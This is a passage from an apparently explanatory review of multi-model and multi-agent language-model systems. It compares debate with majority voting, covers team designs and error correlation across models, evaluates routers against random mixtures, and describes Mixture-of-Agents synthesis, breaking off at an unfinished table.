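In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of voting from the effect of discussion by taking a majority vote before the first round of debate and again at the end. They ran five copies of a small model on seven tests covering arithmetic, grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), medicine, formal logic, common sense and judgements about which of two replies is better. The table shows average scores.

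| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, 3 rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Debate through a central copy, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

The vote scored highest with both models, although it used only five answers per question and two rounds of debate used fifteen. Longer debates did worse, and with Qwen they scored below a single copy. Debate with Qwen fell behind the vote because of arithmetic and GSM8K. On the other five tests, two rounds of debate averaged 70.3%, slightly above the vote's 69.1%. With Llama, the vote was ahead on those five tests as well.

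Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple model of debate. Each copy assigns a weight to every possible answer and picks an answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After reading the other copies' answers, it adds one to an answer's weight for each copy that gave it. If the right answer has weight a out of a total of S, and c of the n answers the copy reads are right, its new chance of answering correctly is

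p = (a + c) / (S + n).

Suppose a = 3 and S = 5, so the copy is right 60% of the time, and it reads five answers from copies that are also right 60% of the time. On average three of the five answers are right, so the copy's expected new chance of being right is (3 + 3) / (5 + 5), which is still 60%. The chance can rise or fall in a particular debate, but it stays the same on average, which makes it a martingale. This result holds when the other copies are, on average, as likely to be right as the copy reading their answers. Identical copies with the same prompt meet this condition at the start.

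The same model may explain why the final vote can get worse. As in the earlier counting problem, a vote over five independent answers that are each right 60% of the time is right 68% of the time. If a debate makes all five copies agree without raising their average accuracy, the final vote is right only 60% of the time. Qwen's arithmetic results fit this pattern. The vote scored 99.0% before the debate and 76.0% after two rounds, fairly close to the 81.4% of a single copy.

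The proof assumes that copies only count answers. A copy that can recognise sound reasoning would give more weight to right answers, so its accuracy would rise, as it did in the treasure-chest example. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that debate can help. The average accuracy of the five copies is better evidence that debate didn't help here. It stayed almost flat from round to round, which suggests that these small models made little use of each other's reasoning.

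Choi and colleagues then tried to push the debate towards right answers. In one version, a copy kept any answer that matched the majority's, and in another it adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. With Qwen and two rounds of debate, both versions averaged 76.3%, better than an ordinary debate but no better than the vote. When they used the answer key to stop copies from abandoning right answers, a five-round debate averaged 82.9%. Copies therefore find many right answers during a debate but have difficulty keeping them.

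Giving the copies different personas had mixed effects. On GSM8K, copies acting as an assistant, a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer scored 93.7% with a vote, compared with 94.0% for copies without personas, and they scored lower when they debated. On medical questions, a team that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 82.4% with a vote, compared with 79.4% without personas, and 84.2% after a two-round debate, compared with 80.5%. Suitable roles may therefore help on some subjects.

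### Four team designs, with and without reasoning

Debate is one way to organise copies. Li and colleagues ran the four designs introduced earlier on Pangu-7B, first with its reasoning mode off. GSM-Hard contains harder versions of GSM8K problems, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions.

| | GSM-Hard | ARC-Challenge | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 61.7% | 86.9% | 84.1% |
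| Plan, then execute | 63.4% | 79.4% | 92.7% |
| Draft, then revise | 67.8% | 91.8% | 89.0% |
| Debate among equals | 62.1% | 90.3% | 85.4% |
| Two opposing sides and a judge | 48.4% | 82.5% | 78.7% |
| One answer with reasoning, no team | 65.9% | 90.0% | 95.7% |

Revising a draft helped on all three tests. Planning helped most with programming but lowered the score on science questions, where a plan is of little use. Having two copies argue opposite sides lowered the score on all three tests, probably because one copy has to argue against the right answer whenever the other has found it.

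The last row is the more important comparison, because reasoning alone gives one copy much of what a team provides. When Li and colleagues switched reasoning on inside the teams, planning scored 64.5% on GSM-Hard, 1.4 points lower than one reasoning copy. Debate scored 91.6% on ARC-Challenge, 1.5 points higher than one reasoning copy, and revision scored 91.5% on HumanEval, solving seven fewer problems. They reported only one team design per test, and not always the one that had worked best without reasoning, so a better-suited design might have scored somewhat higher.

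One possible reason for the small gains is that a reasoning model's chain of thought already contains something like a debate, with objections and replies, so a second copy of the model has less to add. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports that such models write reasoning that resembles a conversation between several perspectives. Base models produced more of this conversational behaviour during reinforcement learning, even though the reward depended only on accuracy. They also improved faster when they were first fine-tuned on conversational reasoning rather than on monologues.

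Debates also used many tokens. On ARC-Challenge, revision had the highest accuracy and one of the lowest average token counts, while some debates ran to about 70,000 tokens. Teams used 6,000 to 10,000 tokens on most of the questions they got wrong, and 2,000 to 4,000 on most of the others. Long discussions were thus often a sign that the model was failing on a hard question.

Li and colleagues also tested three different models of about the same size in a single role, keeping the rest of the team's messages fixed. The models scored between 67.9% and 69.1% as planners on GSM-Hard, but between 79.3% and 92.1% as revisers on HumanEval. This favours mixed teams, which can use the best model for revising.

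### Copies with different tools

The best evidence for same-model teams comes from copies that work in different ways. *TUMIX* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds a team of 15 agents from one model, either Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some agents reason only in text, some run code, some search the web, and others do both. In every round, each agent reads the question and all the answers from the round before, then writes a new solution. From the second round on, the model decides whether to stop, and when it does, a majority vote determines the answer.

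On Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and two years of AIME, TUMIX scored up to 3.55 points higher on average than the best of the other methods, which included majority voting and repeated sampling of a single strong agent. All the methods could run code and search, and all made about the same number of model calls, which makes the comparison much fairer than the early debate experiments. The result also shows that a mix of different agents can do better than repeated runs of the best one, even when they all share the same weights. When the model designed some of the agents, the average score rose by another 1.2 points without using more compute.

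As in other debates, the agents in TUMIX converge on wrong answers as well as right ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, the number of questions that only some agents answered correctly rose from the first round to the second, and the agents converged after that. Coverage, the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly, fell with every round on all three tests. On GPQA Diamond, the agents' average accuracy also began to fall after the second round. Stopping early therefore preserved accuracy and used 49% as much compute as the full procedure.

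With a larger budget, TUMIX raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 21.6% to 34.1%. For 65% or more of the questions, at least one agent had the right answer, but it was not selected in nearly half of those cases.

### Dividing a long job

In the teams described so far, every copy works on the same question. Copies can also split a job into parts, which can help even if no copy becomes more accurate. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four team designs on six tests that require many steps and tools, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All systems had the same budget, which averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. The table shows average success rates for one agent and for a team of copies with an orchestrator.

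| Test | Task | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 35% | 63% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on websites | 32% | 32% |
| Workbench | Office work with 16 tools | 63% | 62% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 52% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 28% |

A company analysis divides naturally among agents: one can read the news, another can read the regulatory filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations, while the orchestrator combines their findings. By contrast, one agent can craft a diorite wall in Minecraft in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting. A team assigned separate agents to the recipe, the inventory and the crafting, although only the crafting needed one, and the messages between them used up much of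 the budget.

A team of peers that debated did slightly better than one agent on Workbench (66%) and BrowseComp-Plus (35%), but much worse on PlanCraft (33%). In another design, agents worked separately and the software joined their outputs without comparing them. This design solved 37.0% of tasks overall, compared with 46.6% for one agent. It had no majority vote, so its poor result isn't evidence against voting.

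The fixed budget explains part of the losses. The single agent took about 7 turns per task and the team with an orchestrator took about 28, which left roughly 670 tokens per turn for the single agent and 170 for the team. A larger budget would give the team more tokens to reason with on each turn.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule that adding agents tends to lower the score once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and test on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, but those results come from only 20 tasks per test. The debate team's gain on Workbench is an exception to the rule. The effect behind the rule is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for correlation between results on the same test. Whether a job divides into independent parts seems to be a better guide than the threshold to whether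 more agents will help.

Kim and colleagues mixed models in 13 teams in a small additional experiment on BrowseComp-Plus. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made only of the stronger model. Mixed debate teams scored 2 points higher, which the researchers attribute mostly to the stronger member.

A much larger example of divided work is a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive integers for any integer n greater than 2. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe how 1,000 copies of an early version of that Anthropic model wrote the proof in Lean in 28.7 hours. One copy led the team and assigned work to the other 999, which used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. The team started with a list of 60 statements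 to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the approach and 47 lemmas from an earlier proof.

Anthropic had produced that earlier proof in September with dozens of agents, a researcher and a special platform for dividing the work. It took 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens. The new team used a third as many tokens and wrote a proof one seventh as long. Team size alone can't account for the improvement, because the new team used a newer model and already had the 47 lemmas.

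Even so, the project clearly needed parallel work, since one copy writing 100 tokens per second would take about 230 days just to write 2 billion tokens. The task also suited a team unusually well. Agents could prove many statements separately, and Lean checked each proof, so one agent's mistake could not pass unnoticed into the work of others. Early attempts in the September project still failed because agents lost track of what the others had done, until the platform gave them a shared record of unfinished statements.

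Jobs with more connected parts may favour smaller teams. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. Total token use rose with team size, and tokens per agent also rose in teams larger than eight or so.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, making a clear request and getting a clear result. They still have trouble working as long-lived peers with no hierarchy, an arrangement closer to a debate.

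## How different the models are: shared errors, specialisation and choosing a model per question

Copies of one model have the same gaps in their knowledge. Replacing some of them with other models can help only if the new members fail on different problems. The gain also depends on how the team uses its members' answers, and is easiest to calculate for a majority vote.

### When a vote beats the best member

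Suppose three models each answer 70% of questions correctly, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 0.7³, or 34.3%, of the questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. A majority is therefore right on 78.4%, 8.4 percentage points more than any single model.

Real models often succeed and fail together. A simple way to include this is to assume that with probability c all three models share one outcome, which is right 70% of the time, and that otherwise they are independent. The vote's accuracy is then

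0.784(1 − c) + 0.7c.

At c = 0.6 this is 73.4%, so the gain shrinks to 3.4 points. In this example, c is also the correlation between any two models' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones.

A majority vote can also do worse than the team's best model. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, all independently. The strong model and at least one weak model are both right on 75.6% of questions, and the two weak models correctly outvote the strong one on another 3.6%. The vote is therefore right on 79.2% of questions, almost 11 points below the strong model alone. The weaker models would each need to be 75% accurate for the vote to match the strong model's 90%.

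| Team of three | Best member | Majority vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% each, independent | 70% | 78.4% | 97.3% |
| 70% each, c = 0.6 | 70% | 73.4% | 80.9% |
| 90%, 60% and 60%, independent | 90% | 79.2% | 98.4% |

The last row closely resembles a real case. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3% right. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When several models got a question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option, so the wrong answers often outnumbered the right ones.

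### Measuring shared errors

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right. Even if their errors are independent, two models that are each right 90% of the time are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm, with 71 models, and one from Hugging Face, with 349.

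When both models in a pair answered a Helm question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even two unrelated models would probably agree more often than chance, but shared wrong answers make a vote less accurate whatever their cause.

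Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on Helm, after the researchers accounted for accuracy. But models from different companies can also make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the Helm questions that both missed, although neither company had publicly described a link between them.

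Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for accuracy in a different way. Their measure, CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option when each picks according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the chance that two independent models with the same accuracies would pick the same option if their errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. If two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options, their expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 65.3%. If they agree on 80% of the questions, κ is 0.42. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would.

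Stronger models made more similar errors in both studies. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than an average pair. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, both overall and within individual subjects. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the trend isn't just due to strong models failing mainly on hard questions. The models were from 2025 or earlier and answered multiple-choice questions, and the trend may differ for the strongest models of late 2026.

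Models' errors also coincide on questions without fixed options. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and the errors of any two of them had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested models on 500 practical calculation problems and measured how far each pair got the same questions right and wrong. The correlation was 0.65 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, but only about 0.38 to 0.54 between Gemini 2.5 Flash and most of the other models. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the forecasting study correlated the size of errors and the calculation study only whether answers were right. On the calculation problems, though, Gemini would add more variety to a team than a second model that behaves like Claude.

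*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates random errors from systematic ones, using questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. One model's answers to a question scatter around their average. This scatter was almost uncorrelated from one answer to the next, so taking more samples can average it out, but the error in the average itself remains. Adding a different model could cancel that error, but across 15 small models these average errors had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with less weight on extreme values. Errors were not noticeably more alike among models from the same family than among other models.

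### Diversity against accuracy

A different model may have less correlated errors but also make more of them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that shows the effect of both. If two models are wrong on shares p₁ and p₂ of the questions and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong on a share of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

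A modest gain in accuracy can reduce shared errors more than a clear gain in diversity. If two models are each wrong 25% of the time and their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.36, both are wrong on 13.0% of questions. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 11.1%. Using models that are wrong only 20% of the time, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 9.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues took the two correlations in this example from real pairs among 15 open-weight models. The models judged whether claims were true, and a small classifier read each verdict from the model's internal activations instead of its text. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. But the share of cases where both models accepted the same false claim was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of classifier,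 the correlation was again lower across families (0.35 compared with 0.42), but shared errors were slightly more common (8.9% compared with 8.4%). The rate of shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% between individual pairs, so a developer needs to measure it for a particular pair instead of relying on which companies made the models.

Diversity helps a little when accuracy is equal. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares majority votes by 200 highly diverse teams with votes by equally capable teams. The diverse teams gave 2.6 more right answers per 100 questions on GPQA Diamond and 0.1 more on AIME. On Humanity's Last Exam they gave 1.2 fewer right answers per 100, because they left more questions unanswered. They gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests.

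### Questions that every model gets wrong

A team's coverage is the share of questions that at least one of its models answers correctly, and it limits the accuracy of both routers and votes. Coverage equals 1 − β, where β is the name Chen (2026) gives, in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, to the rate at which all the models fail together. Correlations don't measure this rate for larger teams because each one describes only two models.

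Pairwise correlations are not enough to calculate β. Suppose three models are each right half the time. In one possible pool, all three fail on a quarter of the questions, and on each of the other three quarters a different model fails alone. In another pool, all three succeed on a quarter of the questions, and on each of the other three quarters a different pair fails. Every pair of models has a correlation of zero in both pools. But coverage is 75% in the first pool and 100% in the second, while the majority vote is right 75% of the time in the first and only 25% in the second.

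Chen measured β directly for 67 models from 21 providers. On 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, or 5.2%, every model was wrong. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%, so it underestimated how often all the models fail together. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 8%.

Test format also affects coverage. When models had to write out their answers to GPQA Diamond questions instead of choosing an option, all of them failed on the same 12.7% of questions, more than on the multiple-choice version. A likely reason is that some model in a large pool will guess the right letter, which makes coverage on multiple-choice tests look better than it is.

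In a smaller pool of 15 models, errors had an average correlation of 0.46 on a mix of four fairly easy tests. A formula in *Hidden Clones* (2026) converts this into an effective number of independent votes,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of models. Fifteen models with a correlation of 0.46 count as about two independent votes, and no number of further models with the same correlation would bring the figure above 2.2. The formula comes from the statistics of averages, so for majority votes it's only a rough guide.

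On the easy mix, the same pool's best member scored 92.3% and coverage was 96.7%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the best member scored 85.0% and coverage was 97.0%. A perfect method of choosing among the members could therefore beat the best member by 4.4 points on the mix and 12 on MMLU-Pro.

### Choosing a model from the question alone

Routing is the most direct test of specialisation, because a router can beat the pool's best model only by predicting which questions another model will answer better. Researchers compare routers with an oracle, which uses the answer key to choose a model that answers correctly whenever there is one, so its score equals the pool's coverage.

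Small models have different strengths. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models with about 7 billion weights each on 15 datasets. Intern-S1-mini and Qwen3-8B often led in mathematics, Qwen-Coder and Fin-R1 in programming, and other models in logic. The leading routers used these differences mostly at the level of whole subjects, and scored about as well as a simple rule that sends every question in a dataset to the model with the highest accuracy on that dataset. On questions that at most three of the 20 models could answer, two of these routers were right 25% and 23% of the time, compared with at most 15% for choosing a model at random. This suggests the routers had some useful information about these questions, but not much.

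In a second pool of 13 leading models from 2025, GPT-5 was the best single model, and the best router's average accuracy was about 4% higher. A router could match GPT-5 at 31.7% lower cost. Several other routers failed to beat GPT-5, and the commercial router OpenRouter scored 24.7% lower, though it chose from a different pool.

More elaborate routers have brought little progress. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average, and the best set-ups were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. One of the simplest methods, which picks the model that did best on the training questions most similar to the new one, came first or second on every benchmark.

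The routers often disagreed about which model to use, in some cases on 70% of the questions, but each gained about as many right answers from these disagreements as it lost. Most of the gap to the oracle came from questions that only a few models could answer. The routers sent these questions mainly to the models with the best overall records, although the models that could answer them were spread more evenly across the pool.

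Lu and colleagues then increased the training data from 23,000 to 302,000 questions, used a larger network to read the questions, and trained it specifically for routing. Together these changes raised accuracy by 1.24 points on average, but the routers were still 13.3 points below the oracle.

Most of the oracle's lead was due to stable differences between models rather than luck. If a model solves a question in one run and fails it in the next, an oracle that is given one answer per model can benefit from luck that could not have been predicted. For example, two runs of the same model, each with a 70% chance of solving any question, would have a coverage of 91% and uncorrelated errors. Lu and colleagues therefore sampled each of nine models ten times per question and counted a question as solved only if most of the ten answers were right. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%.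 Some of the stable differences may be in wording more than in ability, because parts of the benchmark grade answers by how closely they match a reference text.

Chen's results were similar. On the easy mix, choosing the best model for each question could gain 4.4 points. A simple trained router scored 90.6% on held-out questions and the best single model scored 90.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. Two more sophisticated routers did worse than the best model. GPT-5-mini, used as a router and given a description of every model's strengths, sent every question to the best single model.

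### Commercial routers against a random choice

Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six commercial routers in 14 settings. They used 800 questions from 17 benchmarks, in areas including coding, mathematics, knowledge, office work and tool use. They recorded which model each router chose for each question, then ran that model themselves so that all costs and grades came from the same procedure.

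Their baseline sends each question, whatever its content, to Claude Opus 5 with probability p and to the much cheaper Gemini 3.7 Flash otherwise. If the two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and average costs c₁ and c₂, the mixture has an expected accuracy of pa₁ + (1 − p)a₂ and an expected cost of pc₁ + (1 − p)c₂. For each router, the researchers set p so that the mixture costs the same as the router.

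None of the 14 settings did better than this random choice, and 13 did clearly worse. Some of the routers could not yet use Gemini 3.7 Flash, which came out in August 2026, so the researchers also built a mixture from two older models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol. For each router, the table shows the setting that came closest to the Gemini and Claude mixture.

| Router | Cost per 1,000 questions | Accuracy | Compared with Gemini and Claude | Compared with the GPT-5.6 pair |
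|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM Semantic Router | $69 | 80.9% | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| Nadir, two models | $120 | 81.1% | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| OpenRouter, beta version | $57 | 79.8% | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Azure, quality setting | $52 | 79.3% | −2.2 | −1.3 |
| Not Diamond, quality setting | $27 | 77.2% | −4.1 | −1.6 |
| Orca | $29 | 71.0% | −10.5 | −8.0 |

The differences are in percentage points, with margins of error between about 1 and 3 points. When each router was compared only with a mixture of models available to it, the difference was within the margin of error in five of the 14 settings, and the router did worse in the other nine. So part of the gap came from older models, but no router clearly benefited from choosing a model based on the question.

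Not every router was designed to get the most accuracy for a given cost. OpenRouter favours models popular for similar tasks, and vLLM's router ignores cost. Nadir could choose only among Claude models. It cost $120 per thousand questions and scored 81.1%, while the random mixture of Gemini and Claude scored 81.2% at $10.

The routers' choices had little to do with how hard a question was. The researchers compared pairs of questions that differed both in difficulty and in the strength of the chosen model. They took the share of pairs in which the harder question got the stronger model and subtracted the share in which the easier one did. The result can range from −1 to 1, and no router scored above 0.20. Most routers sent nearly all questions from a given benchmark, easy and hard, to the same model. In five settings, questions with long answers also tended to go to cheaper models, although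 these questions are usually harder.

The usual way of judging routers encourages this last behaviour. A right answer counts the same whatever its length, but a long one costs more, so a router can get a better score for the same money by using the expensive model for short answers. In one experiment, a fifth of the questions went to a strong model and the rest to a cheap one. Choosing the fifth with the shortest answers gave a score only 1.6 points lower than choosing the hardest fifth, at 1.5% of the cost.

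### One ability or many: the Rasch model

Wang, White and colleagues also tested whether the models had specialities that a better router could use. They started from the Rasch model, which comes from the theory of school tests. It gives every language model i one ability θᵢ and every question j one difficulty dⱼ. The chance of a right answer is

σ(θᵢ − dⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A language model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Since each model has only one ability value, the models rank in the same order on every question, and a router would never gain accuracy by choosing a weaker one.

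The formula also shows why sending the hardest questions to the strongest model may bring little benefit. At difficulty 1, a strong model with ability 2 has a 73% chance of answering correctly and a weak one with ability 0 has a 27% chance, a difference of 46 points. The difference is only 10 points at difficulty −2, where both usually succeed (98% and 88%), and at difficulty 4, where both usually fail (12% and 2%).

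To allow for specialities, the researchers added a term that depends on both the language model and the question:

σ(θᵢ − dⱼ + pᵢ · fⱼ).

Here pᵢ is a list of k numbers describing what the language model is good at, and fⱼ is a list of k numbers describing what the question requires. The term multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. If the first number stood for chemistry, a model with a positive value would have a better chance on chemistry questions than its general ability suggests. In practice the fitting procedure determines what each number represents, which need not be a school subject.

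The researchers hid one language model's result on a question, estimated the question's difficulty and requirements from the other models' results, and then predicted the hidden result. They measured the predictions by their loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. The loss was 0.27 with no speciality dimensions and 0.24 with eight, each with an uncertainty of about 0.02, so the typical probability given to the actual result rose only from about 76% to 79%. The test was also easier than real routing, because a router doesn't have other models' results on a new question.

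This is good evidence against broad specialities among these 26 models, but an average can hide a larger effect on some questions. Only about a quarter of the questions were answered wrongly by at least half of the models. If the whole improvement came from that quarter, the loss there would have fallen by about 0.11. A small number of dimensions can also miss differences that follow no general pattern. Two models may reliably fail on different questions, as the repeated sampling by Lu and colleagues suggests, without either being better at any recognisable type of question. A router would then have little basis for choosing between them from the question alone, although their answers may still show which model is right.

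The researchers then calculated how many models a router needs. They gave it perfect knowledge of each question's difficulty and let it send harder questions to stronger models. The best pair of models was never more than 1 point below the best selection of any size, even though the router could choose its models using the test results. This shows that adding intermediate models to a cheap one and a strong one helps little. It doesn't rule out a benefit from specialists, since the router could use only difficulty.

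The researchers built their own router for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, which predicted difficulty from the internal activations of a third model. It scored 0.2 to 0.7 points below the random mixture, depending on the budget. Even a router with perfect knowledge of difficulty scored within 0.2 points of the random mixture at all three budgets in the main comparison. Opus was only 1.6 points more accurate than Gemini, while Gemini cost 96% less, so there was little accuracy to gain from choosing between them.

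### Where specialisation may still matter

Wang, White and colleagues accept that specialities can matter in other pools. When a pool contains both cheap and expensive models, differences in general ability are likely to outweigh everything else. When it contains leading models of similar ability, small differences in how well they do on each subject could affect which one to choose. They cite Fugu, a commercial system, for this second case. A later section covers its training.

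They also found a counterexample in SPROUT, an older collection of answers from 13 more varied models to about 44,000 questions. There, choosing a model by the question's source benchmark worked better than choosing by difficulty. This fits the results for small models in *LLMRouterBench*, where different models led in mathematics and programming. A team of small specialists therefore has more to gain from routing than a team of broadly trained models.

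These results come mostly from single questions with one answer per model, and Wang, White and colleagues did not check whether theirs were stable over repeated runs. Their routers saw only the question text, not descriptions of the available tools. Lu and colleagues suggest giving a router the beginning of each model's answer, because difficulties may become visible only once a model starts working.

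A router has more evidence for choosing a model during a long agent task, because it can see the results of earlier steps. *TwinRouterBench* (2026) tests routers on 970 intermediate steps from 520 tasks, including software repairs. At each step, the router has to find the cheapest class of model that still lets the whole task succeed. A second part runs complete software tasks and measures success and actual spending. Switching models during a task adds computation, because the new model must process all the earlier text again, while the old one could reuse its stored work.

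## Combining several answers into one: voting, judging and synthesis

A system that collects several answers has to generate all of them, but it can compare them before choosing one, whereas a router has to choose a model before any model has answered.

### A vote, a judge or a synthesiser

Voting takes almost no compute beyond generating the candidates and suits answers that are numbers or multiple-choice letters, but it fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. One response is to train a model by reinforcement learning to combine solutions, as *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes.

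A judge reads the candidates and picks one. This works for essays and explanations, where no two answers match word for word. Coverage limits how well a judge can do, because the judge can only pick from the candidates it is given. It also has to recognise the best one. For code, unit tests can replace the judge if they exist before the program is chosen.

A synthesiser writes a new answer and can combine a fact from one candidate with an argument from another, so it can help most on open-ended questions, where each candidate may be partly right. Questions with one short answer leave less to combine, and results on them are mixed. In the ATLAS experiments, synthesis from eight attempts helped on Humanity's Last Exam but did worse than a single attempt on GPQA Diamond.

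A synthesised answer can differ from every candidate, so the quality of the best candidate, picked after grading, is a poor guide to how good a synthesis would have been. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) makes this point and compares its synthesised answers with those of each council member, including the best.

### Mixture-of-Agents, layer by layer

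An influential early system for synthesis came from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*. It needs no training and arranges models in layers:

1. **First layer.** Six models answer the question independently.
2. **Second layer.** The software puts the six answers and the question into a prompt that asks for one refined answer and warns that some of the material may be wrong. Each of the six models receives this prompt and writes a new answer.
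3. **Final layer.** One model, Qwen1.5-110B, receives the six new answers in the same kind of prompt and writes the answer that the user sees.

This takes 13 calls. A cheaper version leaves out the second layer and takes seven. If x₁ is the question and Aᵢ,ⱼ is model j in layer i, the input to the next layer is

xᵢ₊₁ = ⊕[Aᵢ,₁(xᵢ), …, Aᵢ,ₙ(xᵢ)] + x₁,

where ⊕ places the answers in the synthesis prompt and + joins two texts.

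The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday instructions. A grader based on GPT-4 compares each response with one written by GPT-4, and the score is the share of comparisons won, corrected for the grader's bias toward long answers. The three-layer system, built only from open models, scored 65.1%. GPT-4o scored 57.5%, and WizardLM 8x22B, the best single model in the team, scored 51.3%.

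One instruction asked for a discussion of the song "Smooth". WizardLM's answer mentioned its 12 weeks at the top of the American chart, and Llama 3's said that Rob Thomas sang with Matchbox Twenty and recorded the song with Santana. The synthesised answer included both facts. The grader gave both this answer and WizardLM's a preference score of 0.99, so picking WizardLM's would have scored just as well. Over the whole test, though, synthesis clearly beat having Qwen pick one of the six answers.

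Wang and colleagues also asked whether the models had to be different. They concluded that diversity helps, because with two layers, six different models scored 61.3%, while six answers from Qwen1.5-110B scored 56.7%. However, Qwen, which scored 43.9% alone, was not the best member. In a fairer comparison from the same paper, WizardLM wrote all the first answers and Qwen combined them, which scored 63.8%, more than the six different models.

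Synthesis also turned out to be a separate skill from answering. Given the same six models' answers to combine, Qwen scored 61.3%, WizardLM 52.9%, and dbrx, the weakest member, 41.5%.

### Self-MoA: repeating the best model

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares a mixed team with repeated samples from its best member. Its method, Self-MoA, keeps the synthesis prompt but takes all the candidates from the strongest model. On AlpacaEval, Self-MoA used six answers from WizardLM, and Qwen1.5-110B again combined them. The paper also tested having Qwen choose the answer most consistent with the others. All four systems in the table made seven calls. WizardLM alone scored 53.1%.

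| | Six different models | WizardLM six times |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the most consistent answer | 53.8% | 60.2% |
| Write a new answer | 59.1% | 65.7% |

Using only WizardLM's answers as candidates instead of the mix added about 6.5 points under either method, and writing a new answer added about 5.5 points with either set of candidates. The mixed team with synthesis beat its best member by 6.0 points, but synthesis over that member's own answers gained 12.6 points. A three-layer mix with 13 calls reached 65.4%, about the same as Self-MoA with seven calls.

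AlpacaEval measures a grader's preferences, so Li and colleagues also used three tests with exact answers: a corrected version of MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge), CRUX (finding the input or output of short Python functions), and MATH. They chose three small models, each the strongest on one of the tests, and tried 13 mixes of six candidates. The general model Qwen2-7B combined the candidates in every mix.

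| | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
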